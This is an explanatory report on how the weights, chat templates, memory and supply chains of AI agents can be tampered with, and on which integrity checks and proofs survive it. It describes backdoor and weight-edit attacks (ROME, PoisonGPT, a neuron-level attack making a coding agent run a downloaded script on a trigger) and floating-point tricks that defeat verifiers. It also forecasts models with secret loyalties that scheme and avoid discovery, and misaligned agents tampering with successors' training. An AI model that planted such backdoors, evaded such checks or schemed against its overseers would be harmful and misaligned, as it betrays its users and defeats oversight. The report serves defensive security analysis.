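# Tampering with AI Weights, Memory and Supply Chains, and Which Guarantees Survive It

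## What makes up the state of an AI system, and who might change it

An AI system built on machine learning gets most of its behaviour from its weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A developer chooses an untrained network, data and a learning algorithm, and training then produces the weights. To run the model, the operator also needs program code, configuration files and, for a system that works over days or weeks, some kind of memory. Together with the weights, these make up the system state, which is everything stored that determines what the AI system does next.

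Tampering means changing that state without authorisation. Attackers can edit weights directly, disturb the memory chips that hold them, poison a model's training data, or slip altered files into the channels that distribute models. Faulty hardware sometimes does similar damage without an attacker. Tampering matters especially for promises that a system behaves well "by design". Such a promise holds only if the state in use is the one that was checked, the check covered everything relevant, the state really had the promised property, and the hardware computes what the state specifies.

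### The state of a coding agent

Suppose a small software company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its code. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory. A controlling program sends the model some text, and the model outputs a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the call and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on tool calls. The company picks Qwen3-Coder-Next, which the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba designed for this sort of work. The model is open-weight, which means anyone may download and run its weights, and the company runs them on a rented server with graphics processors (GPUs).

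*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes a neural network as many simple processing elements that work in parallel. Each element, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a function that turns negative sums into zero, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight is changed to +1, the neuron outputs 4. A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same inputs, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Qwen's model card for the base version lists 48 layers and 80 billion weights, of which about 3 billion process any one token (a word or piece of a word). A changed weight can therefore go unused for many inputs and affect the output only when the model routes a token through it.

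A computer stores each weight in a numerical format. At 16 bits per weight, 80 billion weights fill 160 gigabytes. At 8 bits they fill 80 gigabytes, and at 4 bits, 40. Quantization converts weights to fewer bits by rounding them. In one simple scheme, a block of weights shares a scale, say 0.1, and each weight is stored as a small whole number. A weight of 0.237 becomes 2, which the software reads back as 0.2. The scale is therefore also part of the state, and doubling it doubles every weight in the block. Other formats use floating point, which splits a number into a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like scientific notation. Qwen offers an 8-bit floating-point version of the model alongside the original.

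Two smaller parts of the system, the tokenizer and the chat template, prepare the user's text for the model. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. The chat template arranges system instructions, user messages and tool results into the single sequence that the model learned to expect. Users generally take the template for plain formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a program that runs at every call, usually in a language with conditions and loops. Both parts are tiny next to the weights. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct Files* lists the files of an older and smaller Qwen coding model, with four weight files totalling about 14 gigabytes and only about 11 megabytes of tokenizer and configuration files. These parts also change after release. Qwen's official repository for that model on Hugging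 Face, the largest public platform for open-weight models, showed six contributors and 19 recorded changes within about three months. The latest change affected the configuration of the tokenizer, the model and its text generation.

The company's copy may come from someone other than Qwen. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and members of the public quantize them and republish them in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings into a single file. Fogel and colleagues report over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in roughly 180,000 repositories. If the company uses a stranger's 4-bit copy because it fits on the server, that stranger could have changed any of these parts.

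Model code is the software that does the arithmetic in a model's layers. Most of it comes from general libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers, but some models come with their own Python files, so loading a model can put new code on the machine. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in 2026 that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could download a remote Python file to the local disk before checking for the user's consent.

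The rest of the state arises while the agent runs. Activations, the neurons' outputs for the current input, last a fraction of a second. The KV cache holds intermediate results for text a language model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. (In Qwen3-Coder-Next, 36 of the 48 layers instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size, which serves the same purpose.) Operators can also save a cache and reuse it for later requests, so that it outlives the conversation. The visible text does not always reveal the state. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on one system whose decisions could differ depending on whether the model reused a saved cache or recomputed it from the same visible text.

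A model by itself keeps nothing from a session after it ends, which is why *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) adds a memory system. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent has a window of recent steps for the current session and a permanent database from which it retrieves entries relevant to the current step. Agents also keep ordinary files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) lists instruction files, daily notes, task schedules and cached summaries among them, and says that the agent, an automatic summarizer, an administrator, or synchronization with outside sources can write to them. If the company's agent reads a stranger's bug report and notes down what it learned, the stranger has influenced the agent's state. *Zombie Agents* (2026) therefore argues that defences should treat memory as part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system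 that must be uncompromised for a guarantee to hold.

| Part of the state | Where it sits | How often it changes legitimately | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint files on disk (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights); working copy in GPU memory | Only with a new version or further training | The developer, anyone who repackages the model, the server's administrators |
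| Model code | Installed libraries and cached Python files on disk | With each software update | Library maintainers, the model's publisher, administrators |
| Tokenizer | Small files beside the weights, or inside the GGUF file | Rarely, mostly corrections after release | The same people as for the weights |
| Chat template | Configuration file or GGUF metadata | Occasionally | The same people, and an operator who substitutes another template |
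| Numerical format | The encoding of the weight files, plus load settings | When someone converts the model | Whoever quantizes it; the operator |
| Activations | GPU memory | With every token | The inference program (the software that runs the model) |
| KV cache | GPU memory, sometimes main memory or disk | With every token | The inference program, and indirectly anyone whose text the model reads |
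| Long-term memory | Database and text files on disk | In every session, often at every step | The agent, summarizers, administrators, outside sources |

### Integrity and the means of checking it

Information security has three classic goals, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary entry *information security*. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information, availability means timely and reliable access to it, and integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Stealing secret weights breaches confidentiality, crashing the company's server takes away availability, and rewriting the chat template violates integrity. A system can need one of these without another. For example, an open-weight model's weights are public, but its users still depend on the weights' integrity.

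An AI system has integrity if its state has not changed without authorisation. Researchers on attacks against machine learning often use the word more broadly. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of such attacks counts as an integrity violation any deliberate interference that makes a system produce the output an attacker wants, including a doctored input that leaves every stored number unchanged. An attack on a coding agent can violate integrity in both senses. A malicious bug report from a stranger is at first only an input, but once the agent saves its contents to long-term memory, the state has changed. That change is unauthorised because the company allowed the agent to take notes but did not allow the stranger to decide what they contain.

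The way to check a part of the state depends on how often it changes. For files that stay fixed between versions, the basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* gives the two properties that make it useful: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a value chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same value. According to another entry in NIST's glossary, changing a single bit yields a completely different result. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value for both a 40-gigabyte weight file and a configuration file of a few hundred bytes. The company can hash its download and compare the result with a value from a source it trusts.

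A digital signature helps people get a trustworthy hash value. The publisher processes the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature*, this protects authenticity and integrity, but not confidentiality.

Neither tool suits state that changes constantly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that even weights lack a stable reference hash during training, because every update changes them. The KV cache and the agent's notes also lack one while the agent runs. A matching hash shows only that the model matches the one its publisher hashed, so the comparison will still succeed if someone corrupted the model before then.

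### Sabotage and subversion

The standard example of corruption that survives ordinary tests is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants manipulated images in the training data of a network that reads traffic signs. The network reads stop signs and speed limits correctly, except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. Testing it on images without sticky notes doesn't reveal the backdoor. According to NIST, the attacker normally needs control both during training and during use, since someone has to put up the sticky note. With a coding agent the second step is easy, because the attacker can put the trigger phrase in a bug report. The attacker can skip this step if the trigger occurs naturally, as the name of a target company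 does in its own source code.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on AI integrity by what the attacker gains. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or slower to run. Subversion plants behaviour in the model that advances the attacker's interests. In the running example, a sabotaged agent fixes fewer bugs, which the company would probably notice from its test results. A subverted agent fixes bugs as well as ever but leaves a weakness in the login code. Banerjee and Aarne also consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks.

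Sabotage does not fit neatly into the three classic security goals. It violates integrity because it makes an unauthorised change, but the harm is a service that no longer does its job, so NIST's taxonomy classifies some poisoning attacks under loss of availability. Sabotage can also overlap with subversion. Making an agent write slightly more bugs for everyone is sabotage, but an attacker who plans to exploit those bugs gains from it directly.

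Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three degrees of subversion. A systematic ideological bias appears in every relevant answer, so evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly. A basic backdoor can stay dormant throughout evaluation. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. It works towards the attacker's goals across many situations and adapts to avoid discovery. In their account, a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and the method of attack may be identical. The same poisoned data could produce a crude bias in a weak model and scheming in a strong one. At the time of writing, they judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for such scheming but might acquire them in the near future, so their account of secret loyalties is a forecast.

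### Attackers and their access

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely, given their motives, large budgets and past operations against industrial control systems. The main deterrent for a state is the diplomatic damage it would suffer if caught. Insiders come next, at moderate likelihood. They include foreign recruits, ideologues, employees with grievances, and executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, might tamper with a successor's training to pass on their own goals. Terrorist groups have less money and skill, so they are more likely to resort to crude poisoning of public data.

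Banerjee and Aarne deliberately leave out ordinary criminals because they expect integrity attacks to bring little profit compared with ransomware or theft of weights. But their analysis concerns the most advanced models and the companies that train them, and the reasoning applies poorly to the small software company, whose agent may hold passwords and cloud credentials that a thief can sell. Fogel and colleagues describe such a case, in which the attacker needs only the ability to publish a file. The victim downloads a coding assistant that inserts credential-stealing code into the programs it writes.

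What these people can do depends on their access, and three levels of access cover most cases. The lowest is supplying data or files, which includes planting text where a developer will collect training data, uploading a repackaged model, and writing a web page or bug report that an agent will read. Almost anyone can do these things, including terrorist groups. The methods differ widely in precision. Banerjee and Aarne observe that attackers who scatter poisoned text on the internet cannot control whether it survives a developer's filters or has the effect they want. Someone who uploads a modified chat template, however, knows exactly what the downloader will run.

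Writing to stored weights requires more access, which the server's administrators have, as does an intruder with a stolen password. They can replace the whole model with another, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, so the company may load a different checkpoint from the one it verified. An agent can also overwrite its own weights if it has carelessly been set up to run commands under an account that owns the model's directory.

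The third level is sharing or holding the hardware. An attacker at this level can change the working copy in memory while the files on disk stay intact. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a hosted system in which the model service keeps the model and its adapters (small sets of added weights that customise it) in its own memory, and each agent has a separate address space for its short-term memory. On a server without special protection, whoever controls the operating system can read and write all of this memory. Another customer renting part of the same machine doesn't have that permission and must exploit flaws in the software that separates customers or the physical behaviour of the chips they share.

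## What an architectural guarantee promises and what it assumes

An architectural guarantee is a property that a system is supposed to have on every input because of how it was built. For example, a vendor might tell the software company that its coding agent cannot run a command without approval. This is a stronger claim than saying that the agent rarely does so, because it should also cover hostile bug reports and inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

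### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees about identity concern which system is running, such as "These are the weights that Qwen published." They are easy to make precise because two files either match bit for bit or they don't. But they imply nothing about behaviour, since the published weights may contain a backdoor.

Guarantees about actions limit what the system can do to the world outside it. The company could route every command through a reference monitor, a component outside the model that must approve every action of a given kind. Then no unapproved command runs, even if someone has badly corrupted the model. But this guarantee is narrow, because an agent with permission to edit source files can weaken the login code without running any unapproved commands.

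Guarantees about internal state concern what the system contains, for example that the model has no hidden objective, or that its long-term memory holds only what was legitimately stored there. The company can at least log who wrote each memory entry, although a legitimate writer such as the agent may have copied a stranger's words. It is much less clear what to look for among 80 billion weights to rule out a hidden objective. Berghoff and colleagues point out that people usually cannot understand why a trained network makes its predictions, even when it performs well. They conclude that nobody can be entirely sure a network works correctly under normal circumstances, let alone under attack.

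### Proofs, tests and trained tendencies

A test covers only the inputs someone tried. Even if the company sends its agent 10,000 malicious bug reports and no unapproved command runs, the next report may still cause one to run, for instance because it contains a backdoor's trigger.

A trained tendency is a behavior the model learned in training, such as requesting approval before it runs a command. Tests can measure how often the model does this. But the tendency exists only in the weights, and nothing else stops the command when the model doesn't request approval.

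A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, given stated assumptions. For neural networks, researchers have mostly tried to prove robustness. An image classifier is robust at an image x, for a radius ε, if it assigns the same class to every image within distance ε of x. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. It is sound if it certifies only true properties, and complete if it certifies every true property.

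One method of proof that takes little computation uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 3, a margin of 2. If the margin can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, it falls by at most 1.2 within a radius of 0.3, and "stop sign" still has the highest score. Within a radius of 0.6 it could fall by 2.4, so the method gives no certificate, although the network may still be robust there. The method certifies an input x if m > L × ε, where m is the margin at x, L is the constant and ε is the radius. This calculation covers every image within the radius, which no amount of testing could do. However, it applies to the network as a mathematical function, not to the machine the company runs it on.

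### Four conditions

Whoever checks a system looks at some part of its state at some moment, while the guarantee concerns a machine that runs later. The guaranteed property holds if all of these conditions hold:

- **Authenticity:** the state in use is the state that was checked.
- **Coverage:** the check covered all the state on which the promised property depends.
- **Soundness:** the state really had the promised property when it was checked.
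- **Faithful execution:** compilers and hardware compute what the checked state specifies.

The division into four is a convenient way to sort attacks and defences, but other divisions would work too. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If an intruder swapped the model for another that happened to be harmless, the agent would still behave well, but the company would no longer have grounds to expect it to.

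| Guarantee | Authenticity | Coverage | Soundness | Faithful execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are Qwen's published weights | GPU memory holds the files that the company hashed | The company hashed every weight file | The reference hashes really came from Qwen | The hashing program computes hashes correctly |
| No unapproved command runs | The monitor in use is the one the company reviewed | The review included every route by which the agent could run a command | The monitor's rules have no gaps | The compiled monitor does what its source code specifies |
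| The agent has no hidden objective | The model and memory in use are the ones that researchers inspected | The inspection included adapters, chat template and memory | The inspection did not miss an objective | The GPU computes the function that the researchers analysed |

### Why no guarantee survives unlimited tampering

The "trusted computing base" of a guarantee consists of the parts of the system it relies on, whether or not they are trustworthy. The base differs between guarantees. For the guarantee about commands, it includes the monitor, its list of permitted commands, the operating system that stops the agent from bypassing the monitor, and the processor. It does not include the model's weights, so this guarantee can survive a corrupted model. A guarantee that the model has no hidden objective cannot survive one, because it relies on the weights.

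No architectural guarantee holds against an attacker who can change its trusted computing base, the code and data that implement the guarantee. These might include a monitor's code and its list of permitted commands. An attacker who can rewrite either one can make the guarantee false, for example by adding a command to the list or by installing a monitor that approves every request.

A guarantee that excludes some attackers can still be useful, but whoever offers it should say which ones. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, claims provable control over an AI system's commands on the assumption that attacks come only through software and networks.

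The company could add redundancy by running three copies of the monitor on three machines and requiring two approvals for every command. An attacker would then gain nothing by corrupting one copy, but could still get any command approved by corrupting two copies or the program that counts the votes. All three copies would also fail together if they came from the same tampered download.

Another reply is that a guarantee can survive tampering if the changes are small. The earlier neuron, with inputs 2 and 3, has a sum of −2 and outputs 0. If an attacker can shift each weight by at most 0.1, the sum moves by at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, and the output stays at 0. This guarantee does hold for a tampered network, but only if something outside the neuron enforces the limit of 0.1.

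The company could also put the check on a separate machine or in a chip that software cannot rewrite. This often helps a great deal, because an intruder on the agent's server then needs a second break-in. But the other machine has its own code, updates and administrators, and the company needs some reason to trust those. If it adds another checker to watch the first, it needs a reason to trust that one too.

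### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The best-known demonstration of this regress concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into the binary code a processor runs. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler binary to produce the next one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a binary can pass on information that appears nowhere in the source.

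His harmless example is the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source once, compiles it and installs the result. The source can then define "\v" as "\v", because the installed binary already contains the number. Every later binary contains it too, although the source no longer does.

Thompson then did the same with a Trojan horse, a malicious function inside a useful program. He gave the compiler a rule that recognised the Unix login program's source code and made the compiled version accept a password he knew. A second rule recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both rules into the new binary. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both rules from the source. After that, compiling the clean compiler source still produced a corrupted compiler, which in turn compiled clean login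 source into a corrupted login program.

A reviewer could read every line of both programs and correctly find nothing wrong. The soundness condition holds for the source code, but the faithful execution condition fails. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could instead target an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels.

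*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson actually tried his compiler attack on other people. The compiler never went into general release. Because of a bug, it grew by one byte each time its users recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson was unsure whether they understood what they had found.

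Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered Thompson with a method that uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose the company has a compiler binary A and the source code from which A supposedly came, and suppose A's makers built it by having the compiler compile itself. The check has three steps:

1. Compile the source with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting binary, B, will normally differ from A, because different compilers generate different instructions. But if T translates correctly, B does what the source specifies.
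2. Compile the same source again, this time with B, to get a binary C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of the source, A and B behave the same way, so they produce the same output when they compile that source. A's output would be another copy of A, so B's output, C, must equal A. If A contains Thompson's Trojan, B and C are still clean because T has no rule for inserting it, so C differs from A.

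Wheeler later extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler, formally proved that it works, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. The proof requires the compiler under test to be built by a deterministic process, one that always yields the same output from the same input. T may be slow or even malicious, provided that nothing malicious in it affects this job. Since the defender can choose T after the attack, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick.

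Passing the check shows that the binary matches its source, so reviewers can read the source code instead of the binary. It doesn't show that the source is harmless. The strength of the result also depends on how different the compilers are. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building whole operating systems, obtained identical binaries on three Linux distributions. Wheeler considers this a limited gain in confidence, because all three used versions of GCC and shared other components. Extending the method to hardware is more difficult because chips are harder to compare than files.

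Whether this ends the regress is disputed. Evron argued on a mailing list that the chain of trust could go on forever, until people take something on blind faith (Evron 2009, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). Wheeler replied that one may reasonably stretch the word "compiler" to include many other components. That extends the method to more of the system, but the defender must still trust something outside it. Even so, the defender is much better off, because they no longer rely completely on one compiler and instead assume that nobody has corrupted several independent ones in matching ways.

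Applying the method to weights would be difficult. Training would take the place of compilation, and the training data and program would replace the source code. The comparison would need training runs that repeat bit for bit. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to verify neural network computations without exact repeatability, describes systems that can replay training exactly on different GPUs, but these systems considerably reduce performance and require substantial engineering work. Even if the weights matched perfectly, the company would have to review an enormous dataset instead of a readable program.

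### When rounding breaks a proof

Faithful execution can also fail when nobody has tampered with anything. Most proofs about neural networks assume real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. For example, the common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

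Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a verifier's claims false. They trained small networks on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They took images that MIPVerify, a supposedly complete verifier, had certified as robust, and dimmed each one until it only just kept its certificate. Then they searched within the certified radius by making random changes of about one part in five million to the pixel values. They tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the same network arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out.

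Jia and Rinard had to dim their images to bring them this close to the edge, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for ordinary test images. In those cases, rounding errors in the certifier's own calculations made the certified radius too large. The paper's remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound guaranteed to enclose the true value.

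More careful arithmetic in the certifier does not solve the whole problem, because the network still rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code comes with a formal proof. Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tried, even though the certifier uses the margin rule, which tends to underestimate robustness and so should leave some room for rounding errors. These certificates had little practical importance because their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while the standard radii for these networks range from 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard radii, he found no false certificate for any ordinary test image. His search could have missed some, but the danger looks small for networks that haven't been tampered with.

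An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors larger. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the corresponding amounts. In exact arithmetic these changes almost entirely cancel, so the certifier's calculation stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding either 0.01 or 0.02 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

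An attacker can make a network behave differently depending on the machine that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neurons that compute sums like the one with 16,777,216 and used the results as backdoor triggers. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on one GPU setup, scored 98.11% when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition, although the second never activated in any of the eight environments tried. In these attacks, the stored weights can match the verified ones exactly while the network behaves in a way that the proof excludes.

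Jia and Rinard suggest keeping rounding errors from affecting a network by restricting its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes any error the implementation introduced. However, they note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks for robustness.

Murray keeps ordinary networks and makes the certificate harder to get. His certifier computes an upper limit on the rounding error for every input within the radius, and certifies an input only if the margin exceeds L × ε plus an allowance for that error. It rejected every false certificate he had found and certified no inputs on the tampered networks at the standard radii. On the original MNIST network, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell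 from 35.95% to 16.96%, but measuring the network's rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%.

This method also has a trusted computing base, as Murray states. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program without such a proof, and the theory does not cover specialised hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. The image classifiers he took from earlier work have at most 512 neurons in each hidden layer. At 16 bits, a common precision for language model weights, the method could not certify any images.

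## Editing the weights directly

In a weight edit, someone works out new values for chosen weights and writes them into the model. Murray's change to the MNIST network, which added a million to the output of each neuron in one layer, was a weight edit. In fine-tuning, a developer supplies examples for further training, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights, usually nearly all of them, to fit the examples. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim's own training run then alters the weights.

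An attacker can poison a model just by supplying data, but editing or fine-tuning it requires write access to a copy that the victim will later use. Editing and fine-tuning overlap, because an attacker can calculate an edit and then refine it with a little training, but editing often changes far fewer weights. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compared the two methods on a small language model that sorted news articles. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84% of the model's weights, while a direct edit that planted a backdoor with the same trigger changed 0.02%.

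### Changing one association

The best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), began as a way to correct facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that some middle layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. They take in a vector (a list of numbers) representing a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and output a vector carrying facts about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the editor changes the output vector for that one subject.

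The layer's weights form a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns an input vector k into the output Wk. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The key, k, is the vector that enters the layer when the model processes the subject, and v is the output the editor wants for k, so v − Wk is the correction needed. Each entry of the matrix C is the average product of two components of the layer's usual inputs. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, which is what "rank one" means. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v exactly.

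Suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), so the correction is (−1, 1). C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to W gives

W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

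For any other input x, the output changes by the correction (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). This factor measures how much x overlaps with k, and is 1 for k itself and 0 for inputs with no overlap. The matrix C reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary inputs use heavily. If k = (1, 1) and C is the identity, the input (10, 0) gets 5 times the correction. If the first component of ordinary inputs is typically about ten times as large as the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the same input gets only about 0.1 times the correction. Of all the edits that send k to v, this one changes the outputs for typical inputs least, as measured by the total squared change.

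This is useful for correcting facts and equally for hiding a change. In the first example, a tester could try a million inputs of the form (0, b) and get the original output every time. Vectors in real models have thousands of components and rarely have exactly zero overlap, so an edit disturbs other outputs slightly. But a benchmark averages over many questions and seldom includes the one whose answer the attacker changed.

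The company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 under the name PoisonGPT. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used a rank-one edit to make the language model GPT-J-6B state one chosen falsehood, uploaded the result to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the general point in a joint paper on open-weight models: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves" (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

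### From handcrafted backdoors to Lazarus

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must edit the weights so that the model responds to a trigger, whatever else the input contains. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) did this to image classifiers without poisoning any data, and reported success rates above 96% across four datasets and four network designs. BadEdit (2024) applied the idea to language models by treating the trigger as a key and the attacker's chosen output as its value. According to Help Net Security, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu later planted a backdoor in the built-in lookup memory of some newer models by changing about 0.02% of the parameters.

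ROME-style edits spread one association across a whole matrix. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft note that these edits lose exact control over individual tokens as the attacker's output gets longer, which matters for agents because a command with one wrong token will usually fail. Their Lazarus attack, published in November 2026, avoids the problem by using a separate neuron for each token of the command.

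A language model carries a running vector through its layers, and its final value determines the score of every possible next token. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has incoming weights, which determine when it becomes active, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the running vector. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they contribute so little on normal text that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. An attacker can therefore repurpose them without damaging the model's normal behavior.

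For example, a dormant neuron of the simple kind described earlier, which outputs zero for any negative sum, might receive two inputs: a constant 1, and a number that is 1 if the trigger has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. If the weights on these inputs are −5 and 10, the sum is −5 without the trigger, so the neuron outputs 0 and doesn't affect any token's score. With the trigger, the sum and the output are both 5. If the outgoing weights add 4 points to one token's score for each unit of output, that token gains 20 points and probably beats every other token.

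In real models, the information that the trigger has appeared may be spread over many components of the running vector, rather than held in a single number. Zeng and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers, which do little more than compute a weighted sum. The classifiers could often tell triggered from untriggered text on new tasks, and they were more accurate when the trigger appeared in a tool's output than in the user's request. Part of their accuracy came from the surrounding text, since they still did better than chance when the researchers cut the text off before the trigger.

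The chain produces a whole command because each neuron responds to the trigger together with the tokens written so far. The number of neurons limits the command's length but hardly limits the harm, because a command of a few tokens can download a program of any size and run it with the agent's permissions. In the running example, the trigger could be the name of the software company's repository in a request, the name of a live server in a test result, or a date.

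Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on recorded agent runs, using a harmless command that prints a short message. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, NVIDIA's model for command-line work, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward block. They needed only 23 example runs to set the edit, and the model then produced the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs. The command never appeared in the benign runs, which numbered more than 2,100 for each type of trigger. If those runs are independent and representative, that result is still compatible with the backdoor firing by accident in up to about one in 700 benign runs.

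Qwen3.6-27B was harder to subvert. Editing six neurons made it produce the command in 51.0% of triggered runs when the researchers used 23 examples, and in 83.7% when they used 2,393. The attacker also has to match the command format that the victim's controlling program expects. After a single edit meant to work across several formats, the same Qwen model predicted the exact action in 75% of cases for one agent program and 26% for another, although the examples for the edit had included both formats. It succeeded in 40% of cases for a third program, whose format was not in the examples.

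The experiments establish less about working agents than these figures suggest. At each step of the command, the researchers gave the model the correct earlier tokens and checked whether it predicted the next one. They name this as a limitation and call for tests in which triggered models generate and act freely. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one such demonstration, in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft changed ten neurons in the Nemotron model and set the agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

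The edits did little visible damage to ordinary performance. On 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 and each of two edited versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy on single answers fell by at most about four percentage points, and in one case didn't fall. A company that downloaded only the edited model would have no reason to find these scores suspicious. However, the edited weights contain unusual patterns that automated inspection can often detect.

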